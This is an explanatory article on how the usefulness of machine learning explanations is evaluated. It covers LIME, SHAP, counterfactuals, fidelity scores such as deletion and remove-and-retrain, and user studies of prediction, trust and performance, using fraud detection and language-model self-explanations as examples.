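# How the usefulness of machine learning explanations is measured: fidelity scores and user studies of trust, time and performance

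## What is a model explanation, and what would make one useful?

A machine learning model uses patterns in past cases to turn an input, such as the details of a card payment, into an output, such as the probability that the payment is fraudulent. A model explanation is information about why the model produced a particular output. People want explanations because the most accurate models are often too complicated for even experts to follow. The research field that develops them is called explainable AI, or XAI. It has produced many methods but less evidence about whether they help people.

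Fraud detection is a good example for comparing the different kinds of explanation. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) describe a system that screens an online retailer's payments. A set of fixed rules checks each payment first, and then a model gives it a risk score. The system automatically accepts payments with the lowest scores and rejects those with the highest. Payments in between fall into a "review band" and go to a fraud analyst, who looks at the payment, the score and an explanation before deciding whether to accept it.

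As an invented example, suppose such a model gives a payment a score of 0.60, while the average payment scores 0.10. The payment is for $900, and the customer has tried four different cards in the past week. The analyst could get at least four kinds of explanation for this score.

### Four ways to explain one score

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Here it might give +0.30 to the number of cards tried, +0.20 to the amount, and about zero to everything else. For an image, the numbers are usually shown as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. LIME and SHAP are the two most widely used methods for data like payments.

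LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many altered copies of the payment, feeds each one to the model and records the score. It then fits a simple model, a weighted sum of a few features, to those scores, giving the copies closest to the real payment the most influence on the fit. The weights in that sum are the explanation. LIME uses only the fraud model's inputs and scores, so it works on any model. However, the weights hold only for payments similar to this one, and if the model's scores change erratically even among those payments, no simple sum will describe them well.

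*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows from game theory a rule for splitting a total between contributors who worked together. SHAP starts from the average score, here 0.10, as if nothing were known about the payment, and reveals the features one at a time. In this example, the amount alone would raise the expected score to 0.20, the cards alone would raise it to 0.30, and the two together give the actual 0.60. If the amount comes first, it gets 0.10 and the cards get 0.40, but if the cards come first, they get 0.20 and the amount gets 0.30. SHAP averages over every possible order, so the cards get 0.30 and the amount gets 0.20. Added to the starting 0.10, these give exactly the model's score of 0.60. Two features have only two orders, but twenty have over two quintillion, so in practice the software uses approximations,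 or shortcuts for particular types of model.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a model's score among its inputs satisfies three conditions, one of which is that the parts add up to the score. None of the conditions concerns the person reading the numbers.

Another approach is to show the analyst similar past payments and how each one turned out. If four of the five closest matches were false alarms, the analyst has reason to doubt this alert too. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, imagine a model that first checks whether the amount exceeds $10,000. Two payments just either side of that line could be nearly identical, yet the model would treat them quite differently. Weerts and colleagues therefore also tried matching payments by their SHAP values, which estimate how much each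 detail of a payment contributed to the model's output.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if the amount had been $200, the score would have been 0.25 and the payment would have gone through. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these explanations for people affected by automated decisions. Their example is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted such a person to understand the decision, have grounds for contesting it and know what to change next time. One decision usually has many true counterfactuals, and the smallest change is not always the most helpful, because people can't change some facts about themselves. In fraud detection, a card thief can learn from the $200 explanation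 as easily as an honest customer can.

Lastly, the explanation can be ordinary text, such as "This payment is risky mainly because the customer tried four cards this week and the amount is unusually high." Language models now write such text from SHAP values. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes one such system for spotting money mules, people who pass stolen money through their own accounts. This extra step can introduce errors. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reproduces the prompt from a credit-risk service in live use. The prompt lists the four main drivers of a borrower's score, marks each as increasing or decreasing the risk, and requests two or three sentences. An audit found text that reversed the direction of drivers, even though the prompt had stated it correctly.

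Researchers call all of these explanations local because each explains a single output. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, distinguishes them from global explanations, which describe the model as a whole: its most important features overall, its accuracy and its training data.

### Useful to whom, for what, and compared with what

None of these is best in general. An explanation is useful when it improves how a particular person does a particular task, compared with the same situation without it. Anyone who claims that an explanation is useful should therefore specify the person, the task and the improvement, but people commonly leave out at least one.

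The person and the task matter because the same explanation can be valuable to one reader and close to worthless to another. Ribeiro and colleagues discuss a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to predict the diagnosis. This flaw is very hard to spot in the raw data but easy to spot once an explanation lists "patient ID" among the reasons. Suppose the attribution for the $900 payment gave its largest number to the transaction ID. The model's developer would have found a serious bug, and could remove the column and retrain the model. The fraud analyst, who has a queue of alerts to clear, can't do either. At most, the analyst learns to give this score less weight, and still has to decide about the payment.

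Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations and found that most deployed explanations went to machine learning engineers, who used them to debug the model. Few reached the people who acted on the model's outputs or were affected by them. Balayan and colleagues, at the fraud-prevention company Feedzai, argue that lists of features and scores are too technical for analysts. They took the seemingly sensible approach of building a model that explains its predictions in the analysts' own vocabulary, with labels such as "suspicious billing shipping". After feedback from experts, the model was about 13.57% better at predicting the labels that experts would choose, but analysts could receive better labels without making better decisions.

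The fair control for testing an explanation is a model-only condition, in which people see the model's score or prediction but no explanation. If analysts who see both a score and an explanation outperform analysts who see neither, the improvement may come entirely from the score. Ma counts the model's confidence in its own prediction as a type of explanation, so by that definition a control group shown this confidence would already have an explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) also suggest a more demanding comparison, with how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.

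People don't have to like an explanation for it to meet this definition. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* cites a survey in which over 90% of non-experts found text written from SHAP values convincing, but text that gets the direction of a risk factor backwards can be convincing too. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) also distinguish how well an explanation is written from how it affects the decisions that follow.

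### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of testing explanations into three levels, and most later work uses their scheme.

| Level | Who takes part | The task | For the fraud detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A computed score stands in for the explanation's quality | Remove the features with the highest SHAP values and measure how far the risk score falls |
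| Human-grounded | People, often without special expertise | A simplified version of the real task | Students predict the model's output from a payment and its explanation |
| Application-grounded | The intended users | The real task, or something very near it | Fraud analysts judge real alerts, with and without explanations |

Evaluations lower in the table take more resources and give stronger evidence about real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim think the top level, a computed score, is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the score, while a method is still immature, or where experiments on people would be unethical. Their main rule is that the claim should match the type of evaluation. Someone who says that an explanation helps fraud analysts should test it on fraud analysts, or at least on people doing something closely related.

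*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), a second paper from the Dutch fraud team, is a good example of the middle level. In its first experiment, 102 undergraduates on a machine learning course stood in for analysts, and census records stood in for payments. The model had flagged people as earning over $50,000 a year, and the students had to judge whether it was right. They saw ten cases twice, first with five facts about the person and the model's confidence score, and then with SHAP values added. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and a further test ruled out any gap larger than five percentage points in either direction.

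The comparison is fair and, if anything, favors SHAP, because the students were looking at each case for the second time when SHAP appeared. It is decent evidence that SHAP adds little to a confidence score for students judging incomes from five facts, but much weaker evidence about professional analysts working with dozens of features. Weerts and colleagues expected SHAP to save time and mental effort only when a case has many features.

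Researchers also have to choose what to measure, and they are spoilt for choice. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a research seminar, include a talk by Timo Speith, who went through 160 publications and found nearly 250 properties that people had proposed for evaluating explanations. Much of the argument about usefulness comes down to four measures:

- Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what drives the model's output, and a computer can score it without any people.
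- Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, usually measured by questionnaire.
- Time is how long the person takes over the task.
- Performance is how well the person does the task, such as the share of alerts that an analyst judges correctly.

### How often researchers involve people

Of these measures, only fidelity can be assessed without human participants, so researchers may be tempted to measure nothing else. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) looked at how many papers include human studies. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of academic literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainability. Of these, 253 contained terms that suggested some human involvement. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included a human study of some kind.

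The figure is probably too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed studies described only in the body of a paper. To get into the group of 253, a paper also needed a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". The search terms did not include "user study" or "participants", the terms an author would most naturally use. The search also excluded workshop papers, so it missed the SHAP experiment on students. The original LIME and SHAP papers both report experiments with people, but neither would have counted even towards the 18,254, because a word like "explainable" never appears beside "AI" or "machine learning" in their abstracts. The 18,254 also include some papers that use explanations for scientific discovery and may not need a user study, as Suh and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that even if their search were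 off by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested anything on people.

Other counts suggest that a factor of ten is plausible. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, did include "user study" and "participant" among their search terms, and found 97 papers with human evaluations in five years of just nine conferences. It is hard to believe that all of Scopus held only 128 over a decade. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and counted user studies in 11% of them. The method is rough (the language model agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of only 25 answers), and the three conferences are hardly typical of the whole literature, but 11% is more believable for mainstream machine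 learning research than 0.7%.

A human study can still be poorly designed or reported. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. In many, researchers asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative. Computed tests remain far more popular. Of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 56% claimed to have tested fidelity, about five times as many as had run a user study.

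## How is fidelity scored without people, and what does a high score show?

Fidelity is hard to measure because nobody has the correct explanation to compare with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues observe in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that if researchers already knew which inputs drove a model's output, they wouldn't need the explanation. So researchers test for results they would expect if the explanation were accurate. A simple model built from it should imitate the real one. Deleting the inputs it ranks highest should change the output sharply. The explanation should also pick out features that researchers planted in the data and change when they scramble the model. Many papers call fidelity "faithfulness" or "correctness", and most of the scores apply to feature attributions.

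### Fitting a simple model

LIME comes with a fidelity score built in: how badly its weighted sum misses the model's outputs on the altered copies of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error:

error = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

x is the original input, z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's output and g(z) is the output of the simple sum. The weight π(z) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks. For example, the model might give two copies of a payment 0.50 and 0.20, while the sum gives them 0.45 and 0.30. If both copies have a weight of 1, the error is 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0125, where zero would be a perfect fit.

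Whoever runs LIME chooses σ, which sets the width of the neighbourhood, and a small σ makes a good score easy to get. Almost any smooth curve looks straight up close, so the weighted sum can fit very well across a neighbourhood that contains hardly any real payments. When a model is too irregular for any such sum to fit well, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the user the estimated error next to the explanation.

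That error comes from the same copies that LIME used for the fit. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use fresh data instead. They average a method's attributions over many cases for each range of values of each feature, then add these averages up to predict the model's output on cases the explanation method never saw. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On real data, where features tend to be correlated, SHAP scored highest. On data with independent features, it scored slightly below partial dependence plots, an older method that charts how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. A sum can't capture the effects of features that matter only in combination, so even accurate attributions can score badly if the model relies on many such combinations.

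A related score, infidelity, compares predicted and actual changes in the output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the formula:

infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The vector I lists how much to subtract from each input. The product φ·I is the fall in output that the attributions φ predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. A lower score is better.

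### Deleting the important inputs

The most popular tests are deletion and insertion, which *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed for image classifiers. The deletion test removes pixels in order from most to least important, according to the explanation, and runs the model again at each step. The score is the area under the curve of the model's output plotted against the fraction of pixels removed. If the pixels ranked highest are the ones that matter to the model, the output drops early and the area is small.

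An example is a model with three inputs, f = 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.1c, and a case where all three equal 1. Deleting an input means setting it to 0.

| Order of deletion | Outputs | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | about 0.42 |
| c, b, a | 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | about 0.68 |

Averaging each neighbouring pair of outputs, and then averaging the results, gives the area. For the order a, b, c, that is (0.75 + 0.35 + 0.15) / 3 ≈ 0.42. The more faithful ranking has the lower area, and a is in fact the most influential input. But the area depends only on the order, so attributions of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32 would get the same 0.42 as the true 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, although they make the three inputs look about equally important.

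The insertion test starts with everything deleted and restores the most important inputs first, so a high area is good. There are many other variants:

- AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is Σ[f(x) − f(xₖ)] / (L + 1), where xₖ is the input after k of L deletions. High is good if the most important inputs go first, and low is good if the least important go first.
- Comprehensiveness is f(x) − f(x without R), where R is the set of inputs that the explanation picks out. High is good.
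- Sufficiency is f(x) − f(R alone). Low is good, because the chosen inputs should be enough to produce the output.
- Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, track the model's uncertainty H instead of its score, using 1 − (1/d) Σ[H(xₖ) − H(x)] / [H(x_d) − H(x)], where d is the number of features. Low is good.

### What deletion does to an input

Deleting part of an input usually produces something unlike anything in the training data. Setting a payment's amount to zero, for example, creates a $0 payment rather than one of unknown amount. An odd output may show only that the model wasn't trained on inputs like this.

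Hooker and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. They took an image classifier that was right 76.7% of the time and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a constant colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained new models on pictures damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there and the original drop was not proof that the replaced pixels mattered.

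Their remedy is remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. For each explanation method, they delete the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train five models from scratch, and average their accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy counts as a better explanation. They checked this on artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when they deleted the 12 useless features first, but with retraining it stayed high until they began deleting the informative ones. On three large image datasets, the basic attribution methods they tried did no better than picking pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better.

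However, the score now describes the new models rather than the one being explained. Suppose a suspicious card and a suspicious device usually appear together. If the original model relied on the card, a new model trained without that feature can use the device instead and do just as well, so an explanation that correctly identified the card scores poorly.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred attribution maps before running the ROAR test. This improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add information about the model. They attribute the improvement to blurring turning scattered dots into solid patches, because removing a solid patch removes more information from a picture. On photographs of birds, models retrained without a random half of the pixels were still right 71% of the time, compared with 28% when the missing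 half was one random rectangle. A method can therefore do well on ROAR partly by producing solid patches.

The score also depends on the value that replaces a deleted input, even for the three-input model. Suppose a, b and c average 0.9, 0.2 and 0 across all cases, and a deleted input is now set to its average. Deleting a lowers the output by only 0.05, while deleting b lowers it by 0.24 and c by 0.10. The best order becomes b, c, a, with an area of 0.74, compared with 0.82 for the old winner, a, b, c. SHAP measures contributions relative to the average, so it would rank the inputs b, c, a and would win under this rule but lose under the old one. Neither ranking is a mistake, because the first reflects what happens when an input is typical and the second what happens when it is absent.

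Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, similarly proved that for linear models in general, the methods with the best deletion scores when deletion sets pixels to zero are not the best when it adds random noise. They also compared more than 15 attribution methods on a real image classifier. The deletion ranking changed a great deal depending on what replaced the deleted pixels, so anyone promoting a method could choose the replacement that favors it. Insertion rankings were steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. None of the standard replacements both removed the information and kept the images realistic. The replacement that Picard and colleagues propose, which they generate separately for each model, improves on this trade-off.

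### Planting the right answer

Researchers don't need to delete inputs if they already know which ones the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained models so simple that each prediction used at most ten features, and LIME recovered over 90% of those features on average. This is good evidence for LIME, although models this simple need little explanation.

For complicated models, researchers often plant the answer in synthetic data, for instance by drawing pictures in which only certain objects determine the label. They then measure how well the explanation overlaps with those objects. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, use these formulas:

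precision = Σ|a × g| / Σ|a|

recall = Σ|a × g| / Σ|g|

Here, a is a pixel's attribution, scaled to between −1 and 1, and g is 1 for planted pixels and 0 for the rest. Precision is the share of the attribution that falls on planted pixels, and recall is how fully the attribution covers those pixels. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), combines the two.

All this assumes that the model uses what the researchers planted. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on pictures with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on its training data while using only the objects at the edge, so an explanation that correctly ignored the centre would lose marks. They therefore built a network that counts pixels of particular colours, setting every weight by hand so that they knew exactly what it used. Because this network is very different from,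 say, a fraud model, they treat it as a screening test. Failing is a bad sign for an explanation method, but passing doesn't show that it works on other models.

In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration measured how well heat maps for a breast-lesion detector overlapped with the known positions of lesions in synthetic mammograms. They call this overlap "plausibility", meaning agreement with what a doctor would expect, and their framework lists fidelity and usefulness as separate criteria.

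### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a check that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. They replace a trained network's weights with random ones, which destroys what the network has learned, and compare the saliency maps from before and after. They randomise the layers cumulatively from the output layer downwards, and also one at a time. In a second test, they compare the original network's maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. If the map hardly changes in either test, it can't be showing what the original network learned.

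One measure of the change between two maps is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where n is the number of pixels and d is the difference between a pixel's ranks in the two maps. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

Two methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed. The maps that failed still looked good, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a model. This may be the most valuable result in the literature on fidelity, because it shows that a map can look convincing without reflecting what the network has learned.

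Passing the check also proves little, since a program that used the network's weights to generate random speckle would pass. Whether a method fails may depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a modified version of the check that Guided Backprop passed, using images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label.

### When the scores disagree

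Fidelity tests are imperfect, and they can also disagree about which explanation is better. Suppose a payment's risk score starts at 0.1, rises by 0.6 if the card or the device is suspicious, and rises by 0.3 if the address is suspicious. For a payment where all three are suspicious, one explanation names only the card and another names only the address. The card does better on sufficiency, because alone it gives a score of 0.7, while the address alone gives 0.4. But the address does better on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.7. Removing the card changes nothing, because the device is still suspicious.

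Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that people have to justify their choice of score by what the explanation is for, and can't treat it as a neutral technical matter. Their example is the notice in which American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons. If the notice is meant to help applicants improve their chances, a reason is a poor one if removing it makes no difference, however sufficient it is.

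Different fidelity scores also give conflicting results in practice. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small images. Deleting the least important pixels first, instead of the most important, reversed the ranking of the methods and put the edge detector among the best. The rankings also varied from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when every image gives the same ranking and 0 when the rankings are random, never exceeded 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The study tested only one small network, but newer work on other kinds of model has also found disagreement. *DocXEval* (2026) studied models that read documents and found correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between some fidelity scores, while two scores had no correlation with any of the others.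 Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley values, the quantity that SHAP estimates, on financial and medical risk data, and no version came first on every measure.

Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations to see which scores got worse. Infidelity failed this test when they shuffled an explanation's contents. Complexity and sparseness, which are better for explanations that concentrate on a few features, were better for the damaged version than for the intact one.

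Fidelity scores still have some value. A method that clearly beats random deletion and an edge detector, on several tests and with several replacement values for the deleted inputs, has probably found inputs that matter to the model. A narrow lead on one test is very weak evidence of this.

### Why not ask people?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that asking people which explanations look right can't measure fidelity. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. People judge plausibility instead, which is how convincing the explanation is. A fraud analyst would probably approve of "the customer tried four cards" whether or not the model had used that fact. Petsiuk and colleagues give the opposite case, a model that recognises a car by the road beneath it.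 People would mark down an explanation that highlights the road, although it is accurate and reveals a flaw in the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation. They suggest this may be the worst case of all. Asking the judge how satisfying the explanation was wouldn't reveal that it was false, but a fidelity test might.

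They also think that better performance is no evidence of fidelity. A system could highlight random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Readers would find the words more convincing, so they would accept more of the correct outputs and do better at their task. Judged only by performance, the system would be useful, but its highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. A plain confidence score could help readers in the same way without giving a false account of the model.

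Jacovi and Goldberg's argument is strongest against people who judge fidelity only by looking at an explanation. But a developer who suspects that a model relies on the transaction ID can delete that column and see how the model's output changes. This is a deletion test, so it is a good way to judge fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every method to fail somewhere, since an explanation always leaves something out. They would like researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and kinds of input, rather than declare whole methods faithful or unfaithful.

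A high fidelity score supports the claim that an explanation is faithful to this model, on these inputs, under this test. That matters a great deal to anyone who needs the explanation to be true of the model, such as a developer hunting for a bug or a lender giving legal reasons. It doesn't support the claim that a person will do better with the explanation. The formulas use no data from people, and when Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested people in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, not every gain in fidelity improved participants' understanding. As Ribeiro and colleagues note, an explanation usually can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, and a fraud analyst couldn't use such a description.

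## If people can predict the model's output, has the explanation helped them?

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Researchers test this by hiding the model's output and asking people to guess it, with and without an explanation. Unlike a fidelity score, the result depends on what people learn from the explanation.

The test has two versions. In forward simulation, which Baer and colleagues used in their fidelity study, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output with the help of explanations. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. For example, an analyst who knows that the $900 payment scored 0.60 might have to predict whether it would still need a review if the customer had tried only one card.

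When the output is a category, the score is usually the share of correct predictions, and the explanation gets credit for the improvement:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

When the output is a number, researchers can measure how far away the guess is, so a guess of 0.45 for a score of 0.60 has an error of 0.15. People who already predict well have little room to improve, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

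normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An improvement from 60% to 70% gives 0.25, and so does an improvement from 90% to 92.5%.

### Scoring well without understanding the model

Many explanations reveal the model's output. The SHAP values for the $900 payment and the average score add up to the payment's score, so anyone who sees them can get the output by addition. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore explained some cases and tested how well people predicted the model's output on others.

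People can also predict a model's output by answering the question themselves. If a model is right 83% of the time, someone who knows the right answers can predict its output 83% of the time just by giving those answers. Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the model was wrong in half of them, which reduces this strategy's accuracy to 50%. They also made people predict every case, so that an explanation couldn't score well by helping with only a few easy ones. They compared people's accuracy after seeing explanations with the same people's accuracy after seeing examples without explanations.

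Even careful controls can fail. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) asked language models, instead of people, to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The language models saw only the task description and category names, but on several datasets they predicted the classifier's output correctly more than 70% of the time, even though the classifiers were wrong in half the cases. Presumably both tended to misclassify the same texts. Replacing the category names with labels like "Class_1" prevents this, but then an explanation can score well just by revealing what the labels mean. In that comparison, a fake explanation that only named the category beat all the genuine ones. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a simpler precaution, warning the predictor that assuming the model will answer correctly won't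 work.

### Which explanations helped people predict?

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether people earned over $50,000. The students tried five kinds of explanation:

- LIME.
- Anchor, which finds a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, that nearly guarantees the prediction.
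- Prototype, which shows the most similar known case and the features that matter to the match.
- Decision boundary, which changes the input step by step until the prediction flips.
- Composite, a combination of the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for an altered input before and after seeing an explanation of its output for the original input. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test.

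| Explanation | Reviews | Census records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the changes for LIME on census records and Prototype in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. Even these are weaker evidence than they look, because with twenty comparisons we should expect about one to pass the usual threshold by luck. The students had also seen everything once before, so practice may explain part of any improvement. But the margins of error were around 8 to 13 points, so several of the other explanations could have helped quite a lot without producing a statistically significant change.

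One of the reviews shows how an explanation can fail. The original review called a film "bittersweet", and the model classified it as positive. When that word was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed, the prediction became negative. Anchor's explanation contained only the word "bittersweet", so it didn't show what the model would predict without it. LIME gave only tiny weights to the words that changed. After seeing explanations, students got 7 out of 13 predictions right.

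The students gave LIME and the composite some of the highest ratings, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students made better predictions with explanations they rated higher.

### Predicting a model and correcting it

Most people want to understand a model so that they know when to ignore it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who understand a model also know when to ignore it, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw how much the model added or subtracted for each feature, and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and, apart from one unusual apartment, the same predicted prices, so only the presentation differed.

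In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately, while those who saw the workings of the eight-feature model did worst, even compared with people who saw no workings.

Being better at predicting the model's output didn't lead people to make better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people with the transparent two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature model followed theirs, although copying the model would have made them more accurate on average.

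The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model was bound to overprice greatly because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. People who could see the model's workings corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

One possible reason is that people who can predict a model well have just written down its inflated price, which influences their own estimate. In the third experiment, people priced every apartment before they met the model, and the difference disappeared. But it came back in the fourth, where nobody had to guess the model's prediction, so the guessing can't be the full explanation. A warning that the apartment had an unusual layout removed most or all of the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the strange combination of rooms.

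This is good evidence that people who can predict a model's output won't necessarily catch its mistakes. It is weaker evidence that transparency does harm, because the harm appeared mainly on invented apartments with three bathrooms and one bedroom. For a real apartment with two bathrooms and one bedroom, seeing how the model worked made no significant difference to how far people departed from its price.

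### When language models explain themselves

Language models can write explanations of their own answers, and these often sound excellent. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, used counterfactual simulation to find out whether they are any guide to the model's other answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, people will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Chen and colleagues measured how often such expectations were correct, and how varied the questions were:

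precision = correct predictions / questions that the explanation allows people to answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't often eat pork. But when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there, it answered no. The original explanation was reasonable, but anyone who relied on it would have expected GPT-4 to answer yes to the second question.

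On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%. An explanation's precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found it. The test could at least detect very bad explanations, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected. But they didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the 81% to 84% is due to the explanations.

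*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to longer outputs, where nobody could predict the exact wording. The study split each explanation into separate points, such as "include the key event", and checked whether each one held for a new output. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. The study again had no comparison without explanations, and most people would expect a news summary to include the key event anyway.

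In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Such a large increase in confidence with hardly any increase in accuracy is a problem for anyone deciding when to rely on a model. Hong and Roth describe the explanations as helpful, which seems generous for a gain of two percentage points. The change in accuracy also ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of six, depending on how they had created the follow-up questions. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because a detail in the explanation sounded relevant.

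Mayne and colleagues found larger gains, though their predictors were five language models rather than people. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. When they replaced each explanation with one that an unrelated model had written in support of the same answer, this share fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. Most of the benefit seems to come from reading a sensible argument for the answer, and only a little from any information the model has about itself.

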